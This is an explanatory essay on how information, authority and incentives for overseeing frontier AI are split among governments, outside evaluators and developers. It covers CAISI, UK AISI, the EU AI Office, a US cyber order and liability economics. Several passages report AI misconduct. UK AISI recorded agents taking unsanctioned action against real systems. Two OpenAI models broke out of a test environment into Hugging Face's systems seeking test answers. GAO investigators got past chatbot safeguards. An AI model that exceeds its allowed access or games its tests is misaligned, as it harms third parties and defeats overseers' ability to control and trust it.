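# How information, authority and incentives are divided among governments, outside evaluators and AI developers

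## Three kinds of actor and the work of oversight

Oversight of advanced artificial intelligence means finding out what the most capable AI systems can do, judging whether that is safe enough, and acting on that judgement. Governments, outside evaluators and AI developers share this work.

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Any definition of the frontier needs a cut-off because the best models keep improving. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier while its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit research groups METR and Apollo Research, are organisations separate from developers and governments that test models or examine a developer's safety practices. Government bodies include units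 that test models, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and offices that work under a binding statute, such as the European Union's AI Office.

### Six jobs

"Oversight" covers several different tasks, and arguments about who should do it often go wrong because people have different tasks in mind. If the worry is that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, six things have to happen.

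1. Set the standard. Somebody has to settle how much help is too much, and how sure the tester must be that the model does not give it.
2. Disclose. The developer hands over what outsiders cannot see: the unreleased model, its own test results, a description of the safeguards.
3. Test. Somebody tries to get dangerous help out of the model, or checks the developer's evidence that nobody can.
4. Report. The tester writes up the findings and sends them to the company, a regulator or the public, perhaps with parts blacked out.
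5. Decide. Somebody chooses whether the model goes out, waits, or goes out with restrictions.
6. Enforce. Somebody makes the decision stick, by a fine, the loss of a licence or a stop order, which is a binding government instruction to suspend or block a model.

For aviation software, a private association writes the detailed standard, the Federal Aviation Administration accepts it as a way to show compliance, and the manufacturer produces the evidence. Frontier AI developers have tended to do most of these jobs themselves. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, outside testing was voluntary and ran under confidential contracts, and that developers could heavily influence its timing, scope and publication.

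Different actors can also do different parts of a single job. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenya's AI Safety Institute built test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no record of Kenya running a model itself. It found the same division in twelve African evaluation projects, where evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing power, funding or model access never got beyond partial independence. The sample is small and was studied through documents, but the finding is a good reason to ask which part of a test any "participating" evaluator could repeat alone.

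### Four things an overseer needs

Doing any of these jobs well takes some mix of information, expertise, mandate and incentive. Information means facts about the particular system or company, such as the contents of the training data and the results of internal tests. Expertise is the skill to interpret those facts. A government office with a thousand pages of a developer's technical documents may lack that skill, like a patient holding a copy of her own brain scan. A mandate is legal authority to demand information, set a requirement or impose a consequence. An incentive is an actor's reason to do the job properly, such as money, reputation, votes or fear of blame.

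For decades, economists have studied what happens when one party holds some of these and another party needs them. Four of their concepts come up throughout the debate on AI.

Information asymmetry exists when one party knows things relevant to a decision that the other cannot observe. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), explaining a Nobel prize for work on the subject, noted that borrowers know more than lenders about whether they will repay, and that insurance buyers know more than insurers about their own risk of accidents. George Akerlof, one of the laureates, showed how this can ruin a market. Suppose half the used cars in a town are worth $10,000 and half $4,000, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers will pay about $7,000, the average. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain, and when buyers notice, the price drops to $4,000. Brundage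 and colleagues expect something similar in AI, where a careful developer pays for its safety work and a careless one makes the same claims while spending less.

One remedy is a signal that is hard to fake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts audits and certification as such signals and attributes their value to their cost. But if careless firms can pass an audit as cheaply as careful ones, buyers learn nothing from it, however expensive it is for everyone.

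An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who decides on it. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, uses the traditional example of a factory whose smoke harms its neighbours. The owner counts wages and fuel but not the neighbours' medical bills, so the factory produces and pollutes more than it would if the owner had to pay those bills. A tax equal to the harm would make the owner bear the cost, which economists call internalising it. Bargaining can sometimes do the same, as when a neighbour pays the factory to cut its smoke. But bargaining requires clear rights, low transaction costs and no information asymmetry, and AI tends to fail on all three. Millions of people are potential victims of a model's misuse, but they do not know which of them will be harmed and cannot check what precautions the developer took. *Data Governance for Generative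 and Agentic AI* concludes that where the externality is large and the asymmetry deep, disclosure alone will not correct the incentive, so liability rules have to. Competition makes the problem worse, since a firm that slows down for safety bears the whole delay while its rivals carry on. Clark and Hadfield (2019), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, called this a collective action problem that needs regulation.

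The principal–agent problem arises when one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests differ and whose conduct is hard to monitor. Parents who hire a babysitter face a mild form of it. The version that matters most for oversight involves three people. In a model that the economist Jean Tirole published in 1986, an owner hires a foreman to watch a worker, and both the foreman and the worker know more about the job than the owner does. *Market power and regulation* (2014), from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, explains that the foreman and worker may then collude to hide what they know. If the owner is a legislature, the foreman a regulator and the worker a company, the regulator can end up as the company's advocate. An outside evaluator can also take the foreman's role, but the company it evaluates may be paying it, which makes the problem harder.

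Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator's decisions shift towards the interests of those it regulates. A restaurant inspector who learned the trade in local kitchens, relies on chefs to explain new equipment, and hopes to manage one of the restaurants some day could come to favour them without being bribed. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also notes that capture need not be corrupt. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names three conditions that encourage it: fast innovation, information asymmetry between industry and regulator, and resources concentrated in a few firms. AI meets all three. Policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to the people who have it, and those people mostly work for the companies. A government that relies on industry for expertise may therefore weaken its own incentive to act.

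### Who should write the rules

These problems arise in the first job on the list, setting the standard. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes two ways this goes wrong, depending on who writes the standard.

If legislatures and regulators write the rules, the rules will have a technical deficit, meaning they lack the detail a developer needs to know how its system has to perform. Hadfield and Clark contrast this with Canada's rules for toys. A plush toy fails if its outer fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. A manufacturer can test for that in an afternoon. A law that requires an AI system to be "fair" specifies no such test, and statisticians have several measures of fairness that no system can satisfy all at once.

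Governments know about this gap, and most have hoped that industry standards bodies would fill it. Hadfield and Clark doubt these bodies will. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires a business to adopt an AI policy, set objectives such as fairness and assess itself against them, which leaves the technical detail to the business.

Hadfield and Clark call the second failure a democratic deficit, because private bodies that answer to no electorate end up making political choices. Private standards are harmless enough when everybody wants the same thing. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private body, developed safety standards for steam boilers, which had been exploding on riverboats, and everybody wanted the explosions to stop. But people disagree about what counts as discrimination, and courts and specialised regulators settle that question by legal argument. In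 2021 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a technical report on bias in AI that offers statistical measures for the same question. Most members of ISO's technical committees work for companies that will adopt the standards, and the public has to buy the documents to read them, which cost Hadfield and Clark about $2,500 for fourteen.

Their remedy is a system of regulatory markets, in which governments set the required outcomes and developers must hire a licensed private regulator to meet them. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the firms the scheme would cover, and that affiliation is relevant when weighing the proposal. The diagnosis is fairly sound without the remedy, though it needs two amendments.

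One comes from their own account of China. A Chinese standards committee working under government authority turned a 2023 regulation on generative AI into numerical tests. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. A state can evidently produce precise rules quickly. It is unknown whether those rules make the systems better, and regulators may favor refusal rates mainly because they are easy to count.

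The argument also needs amending because some of the missing detail is missing for everybody. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) compared legal texts from the EU, the US and China with the research of the time and found requirements that no available technique could meet or enforce. For instance, governments had no way to verify whether somebody was training a large model. Having engineers write the rules instead of legislators does not help if the engineers have no test either.

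Technical and political questions are also harder to separate for frontier risks than for boilers. Nearly everyone agrees that a model should not help make a biological weapon. But how much residual risk to accept, and how much legitimate biology to obstruct to reduce it, is a choice about values that engineers have no special right to make.

### What each actor tends to hold

The table sets the three actors against the four attributes.

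| | Information | Expertise | Mandate | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | High: they hold the models, training records and internal test results | High on their own systems, weaker on harms outside the company | None over others; they control their own releases unless a law intervenes | Mixed: accidents cost them customers and trust, delay costs them market position, and much of the harm would fall on others |
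| Outside evaluators | Whatever the developer grants, often no more than an ordinary user gets | High in testing, but spread over few organisations | None of their own | A reputation for accurate findings, against the need for continued access and sometimes fees |
| Government bodies | Low, unless a law or an agreement brings it in | Uneven, and hard to recruit and keep | High where a legislature has granted it; a testing unit may have none | Public safety and blame for disasters, against fear of driving the industry abroad |

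These are tendencies, and each row has exceptions. Some government units are expert. Brundage and colleagues report that CAISI and UK AISI tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. The researchers doubt that most governments can build such skill at scale, and they favour private auditors under public supervision. Several of the researchers work for organisations that assess AI, so they have a stake in that conclusion, though the small number of government institutes like these two does support it.

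Evaluators' weak point is their independence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) presents freedom from commercial and contractual ties to developers as a strength of third-party evaluation, but it also notes that evaluators need access and permission from developers to do the work. An evaluator who publishes a harsh account of one test therefore risks being refused permission for the next.

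Developers have differing incentives. Anthropic let METR review its report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and OpenAI obtained outside review of the safety work for its gpt-oss release. A few companies still accounted for most of this participation, which is a burden that their less open competitors avoid.

### Four questions, in order

Anyone designing or judging an oversight arrangement can begin by identifying the fact that the decision depends on and finding out who knows it today. If nobody does, a duty to disclose will produce documents without the needed fact, and the money should go into research instead.

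When those who hold the information profit from a favourable answer, their word is not enough. Someone else needs the access and skill to test their claims, and a secure enough position to publish unwelcome results.

The third question is who may act. A finding that a model is dangerous is only advice until it reaches someone with the authority to delay or restrict the model. This question comes third because an office has little use for the power to block models if it can't tell which ones to block.

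The last question is who has an incentive to oversee AI. An essay in Just Security, written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, argued that the actors with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, while those with the most interest have the least leverage. That is too simple as a general rule, since some developers have invited scrutiny. But the essay also described states that had full legal power to regulate and held back for fear of driving innovation elsewhere. Someone designing an oversight system without considering incentives would count those states as overseers.

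## What governments can order and what they can know

A government body can have a mandate but lack the information to use it, or have good information but no mandate. Anyone assessing such a body should therefore consider separately what it can legally compel and what it can find out with its staff, money and access.

In American car safety, one government agency does well at both gathering evidence and setting rules. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars carrying dummies into walls, analyses and publishes the measurements, and sets national standards. It can set rules based on its findings, which a research laboratory could not, and it does not have to rely on manufacturers' accounts of what happens in a crash. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* contrasts the agency's work with AI, where testing looks very different.

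An office's powers depend on its statute, and its name is a poor guide to them. The statute determines whether the office can demand documents or the model itself, and whether it can order a company to fix, delay or withdraw a model. It also determines what happens to a company that refuses, and an order that a company can refuse without consequence is only a request.

How much a government office can know about a model depends on how many of its staff can run tests themselves, how much computing power it can buy, which versions of the model it sees and for how long. Some knowledge is available to anyone. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that investigators for the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) got past the safeguards of four public chatbots in under twelve hours each, though the GAO acknowledged that it ran too few trials to compare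 them. But the public gets access to a model only after its release, when a government can no longer order a delay.

### Where the right to give orders comes from

An order to hold back a model binds a company even if the company thinks the order is mistaken. In a democracy, the justification is that the people behind the order answer to others. Voters elect a legislature, the legislature gives an office certain powers by law, ministers answer for how the office uses them, and a company can go to court if it thinks the office has overstepped. An outside evaluator may understand the model better than anyone in the office, but nobody elected it or can vote it out, and the company never agreed to obey it. This difference matters most for value judgements, such as how much risk to accept.

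Authority passes from voters to legislatures to government offices, but none of these steps adds technical knowledge. Voters choose representatives largely for their aims, and a legislature can make an office responsible for biological-weapons risk even if no one there knows how to test for it.

An office can also lose legitimacy while keeping its expertise. If its role rests on a minister's decision rather than a statute, the minister can withdraw it. If the office works in secret, voters and courts have little to judge it by. CAISI, the American testing unit, has run into both problems.

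### CAISI

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and became CAISI under President Trump. In autumn 2026 it changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name uses the terminology of an executive order of 29 September. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

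CAISI has almost no power to give orders. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, and no statute sets out its responsibilities. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to it.

CAISI does better on what it can know, though money limits it. Transformer credits it with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on OpenAI's models. Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer counts about $15 million by including half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. This difference explains why published comparisons with Britain disagree. Transformer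 reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and the Associated Press reports about eight times, but both imply that UK AISI gets roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

Brundage and colleagues credited both UK AISI and CAISI with finding flaws that developers then fixed. More recent evidence favours UK AISI, which has more money. Transformer looked at the safety documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models, and found several vulnerabilities credited to UK AISI and none to CAISI. This is a rough measure, since CAISI may have found flaws that the companies did not list, but one would expect such a difference because UK AISI has more than three times as many staff.

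CAISI's troubles in 2026 had more to do with politics than with its size. In April, the White House forced out its new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. According to Transformer, observers attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, would stand in. In November, the Associated Press found that CAISI still had no permanent director.

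In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out a new executive order. The officials included National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, and testing continued internally, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models CAISI tests, argued for preserving the unit. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, but publication had not resumed by November.

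No longer publishing its findings is a serious loss for CAISI because it has no power to compel developers to act. A regulator that finds a dangerous flaw can order a repair and keep the details secret, but CAISI can only tell people about the flaw. When it published its findings, customers, journalists, legislators and other researchers could use them to put pressure on a developer. Now it tells only officials, who may ignore the findings without anyone outside government noticing.

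In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political appointees will soften findings to suit the industry, while others expect the move to bring the centre attention and money.

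Both could turn out to be right. When the Commerce Department used export controls to block Mythos and Fable in 2026, CAISI's evaluations had little effect on the decision, according to Transformer, even though CAISI is part of that department. Moving CAISI's officials closer to such decisions might give them more influence. It would also make inconvenient results easier to suppress, because no law requires anyone to publish them.

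In the United States, one office has the knowledge and another has the power to give orders, and nothing obliges the second to listen to the first.

### UK AISI

Britain's institute has a similar legal position but a much better practical one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) records that it has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. Its staff measure what models can do, attack their safeguards, and run "human uplift" tests, which check how much a model adds to what a person could already do without it. In July 2026 it published an account of nineteen occasions, across ten test runs, on which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. The institute did not need anyone to report these events because they happened in its own tests.

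It is also better connected. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Transformer reports that its interim director came from GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency. A worrying result can pass from the person who ran the test to the prime minister in very few steps.

The head of government's options are then less clear. Schwab and colleagues count twelve binding provisions in British law that bear on general-purpose AI. All twelve are in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none puts a duty on the developer of such a model. They did not examine national-security law, which may provide further powers. Unless it does, a prime minister convinced that a model was too dangerous to release would have to persuade the company to withhold it or stretch a law written for another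 purpose.

One argument against giving testers the power to impose penalties is that a company may show an unreleased model more readily to people who cannot fine it. Pilots, similarly, report their own mistakes more readily to a body that won't take away their licences. India's AI guidelines deliberately follow this reasoning and propose a national incident database where reporting carries no threat of a penalty.

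The argument for keeping testers powerless is sound for most tests, because a developer gains from learning about a flaw before its customers do. It is weakest when an honest result would delay a valuable release, which is also when oversight matters most. The developer can then submit the model late, narrow the test or decline it, and a tester who depends on goodwill cannot prevent this. Keeping testers powerless makes sense only if another office can intervene in such cases, and Britain has no such office for general-purpose models.

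### The EU AI Office

The European Union's AI Office has the powers the other two lack. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission, which includes the Office, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

The Office can first send a binding request for information, and a company that ignores it or gives a misleading answer risks a fine. If the reply is not enough, the Office can demand access to the model and evaluate it directly. It can then order corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Developers of general-purpose models can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) specifies that the higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600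 million. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He added that an order to stop using a system until its owner proves compliance may hurt more than a large fine.

The Office used the mildest of its powers within a month. On 29 August it sent two sets of requests, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than thirty companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined the Office's informal compliance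 talks. Mondaq's account mentions no fine, and the public record so far shows no use of the stronger powers.

The EU AI Office has less capacity than authority. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) described Brussels as the world's top AI regulator. Five days earlier, Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) had put the staff of the Office's evaluation unit at 36. That unit is only part of the Office, but it would have to examine a model if a developer's reply was unsatisfactory. It can investigate one company thoroughly but would struggle to investigate several at once, since each has more engineers working on a single model than the unit has staff.

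The Office makes up for this partly by buying help. Schwab and colleagues note that the Office has a contract with METR to support its methods for assessing loss of control, the risk that people can no longer correct a system or shut it down. The contract is one of five covering different large-scale risks.

The Office also relies on tips. Officials can learn from documents only what they think to ask about, and insiders can tell them what to ask. The Office has opened an inbox where employees and contractors can report a developer and answer follow-up questions anonymously. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about the model's developer through a separate channel. The general complaints tool is less useful because it excludes the duties on general-purpose models and requires complainants to identify themselves.

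An incident in July shows why such channels matter. Two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, looking for answers to the test they were taking. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complaining that the EU learned of the breach from a company blog post. If he is right, more power alone would not have been enough. Developers of the riskiest models must already report serious incidents to the Office "without undue delay", but the Act sets no deadline in hours or days, so a company can take a while before anyone can show that it broke the rule.

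The Office supervises only some AI systems. National authorities supervise most of the others within their borders, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would serve as their single contact point.

### The American order of June 2026

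The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, before the halt to CAISI's reports, concerns what AI models can do in cyberattacks. It takes a different approach to obtaining information.

First, security agencies develop secret benchmarks for a model's hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American signals intelligence, uses them to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for access to the model for up to 30 days. After that, "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, get early access so that they can fix their systems before attackers can use the model.

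A developer can decline all of this. According to the National Law Review, the order expressly rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or approval of AI models. A company might still hesitate to refuse a government that could use other powers, such as export controls.

The government could learn a good deal from this arrangement, at least about hacking. The NSA has expertise there that a civilian office would struggle to build, and 30 days with an unreleased model is more useful than any amount of time with a released one. But the benchmarks do not cover biological weapons or loss of control, and NIST, which usually handles American AI standards, is only consulted.

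Secrecy has a plausible justification here, because a public benchmark for hacking ability could show attackers what to aim for and let developers train their models to score just below the threshold. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes the drawbacks of secrecy. The NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides alone which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The order also gives no criteria for becoming a trusted partner, although that status brings early access to the most capable models.

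The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already work in secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not need developers' money. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. These measures would make errors less likely and favouritism harder, but voters would still not know how dangerous a model has to be to concern the government.

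The framework that puts the order into practice remains largely undisclosed. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that an official confirmed on 3 August that the administration had finished it, but gave no details of its contents. Four days later, Tucker (2026) found in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details were still confidential. CNA reports that CAISI has a role in the framework. In September, the leaders of six companies also signed voluntary commitments on controls and audits. By November, the administration had not said how it would monitor them.

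Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that officials should explain decisions this important in public. His objection concerns the chain of accountability that justifies a government's orders. An agency can keep a test secret and still be accountable for how it uses it, if a legislature or a court can examine the test. Without that oversight, the public has to trust the NSA much as it once had to trust the developers.

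### Twenty other jurisdictions

The United States, Britain and the EU are unusual in having testing bodies this prominent. Schwab and colleagues examined how far the pattern holds across nineteen countries and the EU, none of which is home to a frontier developer by their measure. The group includes Britain, Japan, Brazil, India and Kenya, but not the United States or China.

Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the researchers searched each jurisdiction's laws, regulations, guidance, strategies and bills, accepting only primary texts. They kept 101 documents that either define general-purpose AI or respond to risks specific to it, and extracted every provision on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. When a completed search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts checked the results for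 each jurisdiction.

Of the 382 provisions found, 85, or 22 percent, were binding law. The EU and Brazil accounted for 44 of the 85. Ten jurisdictions had no binding provision of their own.

The provisions on evaluation were weaker still. Of 136, only six were binding, and two of those applied to the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's framework law on AI. (The paper's abstract mentions only the EU, although its own count includes both.) Most of the provisions, 90 of the 136, let organisations assess themselves.

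Fewer than a quarter of the risk assessment provisions in the study require anyone to send the result to a named authority. A government may therefore require a company to assess the dangers of its system but have no right to read the assessment. Outside the EU, developers also have no binding duty to report serious incidents.

None of the named safety or evaluation institutes in the sample has enforcement powers. Eleven jurisdictions have an evaluation body of some kind, but only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings. Schwab and colleagues also listed 144 public bodies that help govern AI. Nearly half have enforcement powers, but these are mostly older ministries and sector regulators. Of the 31 bodies created specifically for AI, four have such powers: the AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a commissioner proposed in a Kenyan bill.

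The separation between CAISI and the officials who block models is typical of how governments handle AI. They created new offices to understand the technology but left the power to act with existing ones, because a research institute needs only funding, while giving it power over companies requires a statute and a political fight.

These percentages are based on counts of text sections, so a strong duty counts as much as a weak one. Schwab and colleagues based their categories partly on the AI Act, which they acknowledge favours the EU. They chose the sample deliberately, so the percentages do not represent the world as a whole. The sample also excludes defence and national security.

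Guidance can also carry force without being legally binding. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, yet an expert told the researchers that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In the Emirates, the central bank's guidance on AI is formally advisory, but a bank that disregards it risks its licence. In both cases the government has leverage because it already controls something the company needs. The governments in this sample would have much less of that leverage over a frontier developer in California, which needs no licence from Tokyo or Abu Dhabi. The number of binding provisions is therefore a better guide to a government's power over frontier developers than to its power over a local bank.

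### Hiring people who could earn more elsewhere

A legislature can give an agency a new mandate faster than the agency can hire the experts to carry it out. Kratsios told a House committee in July 2026 that governments have trouble recruiting in general, and more trouble recruiting the specialists who test AI models, because private employers pay them more. If a good specialist costs $500,000 a year in salary and overheads, CAISI's $10 million budget would pay for twenty of them and leave nothing for computers.

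Governments have a few ways to close the gap, and each affects the risk of capture differently.

The first remedy is special pay. The US Congress has long let banking regulators set salaries outside the ordinary civil-service scale. Officials who earn competitive salaries have less reason to please a future employer, so this remedy carries the least risk of compromising them individually. The risk lies instead in how the office is funded. Some banking regulators are funded by fees from the banks they supervise, and a similar levy on AI would fall on a handful of companies. If two or three of them paid most of an office's salaries, they could put its payroll at risk by threatening to move abroad.

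Kratsios favours tours of duty, in which experts join the government for a few years. This brings in people with current knowledge, which matters because methods in the field go out of date quickly. But most of them will look for their next job among the companies they have been testing, and they know this when they write their reports. A rule against joining such a company for a year or two after leaving would help, but it would also deter many of the people the government wants, since so few employers do this work. The office also loses some of its knowledge whenever an expert leaves.

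Secondments, in which an employer lends someone to the government, are quick and cheap, but they are the riskiest of these arrangements when the lender is a developer. The borrowed engineer expects to return to the company, may still be drawing its salary, and could spend the secondment looking at a rival's unreleased models. Barring the engineer from work on the company or its rivals would remove the conflict, but the industry is so small that this would leave little to do. Universities and nonprofit laboratories are safer lenders, though fewer of their staff have worked on the largest models.

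Contracts like the one between METR and the AI Office let governments use outside evaluators instead of hiring their own. The question is then whether the contractor is independent, since it needs developers' cooperation for the rest of its work.

Industry experience can also count against a candidate for reasons unrelated to capture. Burns had the background that an office like CAISI needs, but the reported objection to him was the company he had worked for, so a higher salary would not have kept him in the post. Bills before Congress would write CAISI's role into law, and Transformer expects the added stability to help the office attract talent.

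## What developers gain and lose from safety and regulation

Governments with too few specialists get much of what they know about frontier models from the companies that build them. How far they can trust those companies depends partly on what the companies gain or lose by being careful, and on which rules the companies want.

### A profitable release that leaves society worse off

Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $10 billion but carry a 1 percent chance of causing $2 trillion in harm, perhaps by helping someone shut down a continent's power grids. (These figures are fictitious.) The expected harm is 1 percent of $2 trillion, or $20 billion, so releasing the model would leave society $10 billion worse off on average.

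If the developer must pay for the harm it causes but owns only $500 billion, a court can take at most $500 billion. At a 1 percent chance of harm, its expected cost is $5 billion. This is $5 billion less than it expects to gain from releasing the model, so it releases it. Liability would deter the release only if the company owned more than $1 trillion.

The same gap affects spending on safeguards. Suppose the developer could cut the chance of disaster to 0.1 percent for $6 billion. Expected harm would fall by $18 billion, a net gain to society of $12 billion. But the developer's expected liability would fall by only $4.5 billion, so it would lose $1.5 billion on the safeguard.

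| | Company's expected gain | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | 0 |
| Release without the safeguard | $5 billion | –$10 billion |
| Release with the safeguard | $3.5 billion | $2 billion |

A fuller account would also count what customers gain beyond the price they pay. If that gain exceeded $10 billion, even the unprotected release would benefit society on balance, though the protected release would still be better by $12 billion.

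### The judgment-proof problem

A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay everything it legally owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this affects incentives. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible $100,000 judgment as if it were $30,000. An electric company with $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and then spend too little on running it safely.

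In Shavell's model, *x* is the cost of taking care, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *L* is the harm if one happens. Society does best when *x + p(x)L*, the cost of care plus the expected harm, is as small as possible. But a company that is liable for the harm and has assets *y* smaller than *L* can lose only *y*. If it cares only about its average outcome, it minimises *x + p(x)y* instead and spends too little on care. If *y* is small enough, it spends nothing. Shavell (2005) later modelled individuals instead of firms but expected many of the conclusions to hold for both.

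A company's incentive to take care also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, it pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Shavell found that negligence gives the stronger incentive, since a careful company escapes liability. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a reply to that analysis, found that strict liability produces more care when care costs money instead of effort. Safeguards on AI models cost money, in salaries, computing power and delayed sales, so the case for negligence looks weaker here. A negligence rule also requires courts to know what proper care is, and the technical standards they would need to judge this are largely missing for frontier models.

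Shavell considered several remedies, including compulsory insurance, and thought a combination would probably work best. Requiring a minimum level of assets would shut out companies that could pay for the expected harm but not the worst case. For AI, a requirement large enough to cover a catastrophe might exclude every developer. Courts can sometimes make shareholders or a parent company pay, which helps if they have money and can control what the company does. The threat of prison can influence executives whose companies have too little to lose.

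Direct safety regulation avoids the problem by requiring precautions in advance. But the regulator has to know which precautions to require, and a company that follows the rules doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen. It will therefore take on too many risky projects, even if it runs each one properly.

### What fines, lawsuits and reputation can correct

A fine can deter a developer even if it is far smaller than the harm. The developer in the example gains $1.5 billion by leaving out the safeguard, so a $2 billion fine would deter it if it were certain to be caught. If the regulator caught only one violation in ten, the fine would have to exceed $15 billion. The EU caps fines at 3 percent of turnover, so it could impose one that large only on a company with annual turnover above $500 billion. A regulator that can't raise its fines can achieve the same deterrence by inspecting more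 often.

Lawsuits work best for harms that victims can trace and the company can afford, such as a chatbot leaking a customer's files, and worst for catastrophes, which may cost more than the company owns. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, has argued that developers already face massive product liability if their models enable a damaging cyberattack. He is right that this gives them a reason to be careful, but the threat stops growing once the damage exceeds their assets.

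Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to keep liability and add regulation. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei's argument that companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have obeyed a new AI law. Amodei's position fits Shavell's analysis better than relying on lawsuits alone does.

Reputation gives companies another reason to be careful, mostly towards their customers. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, report that businesses hesitate to adopt AI because they cannot measure its risks, and that some suppliers have promised unlimited compensation to keep sales up. A supplier that could show its system was reliable would have an advantage. Tomei and colleagues model how an investor weighs such risks as *E(X) – λσ(X)*, where *E(X)* is the average return, *σ(X)* measures how much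 the return varies, and *λ* is the investor's dislike of that variation. The formula covers only private returns, so harm to a stranger affects the calculation only if a court, a regulator or an angry customer turns it into a cost.

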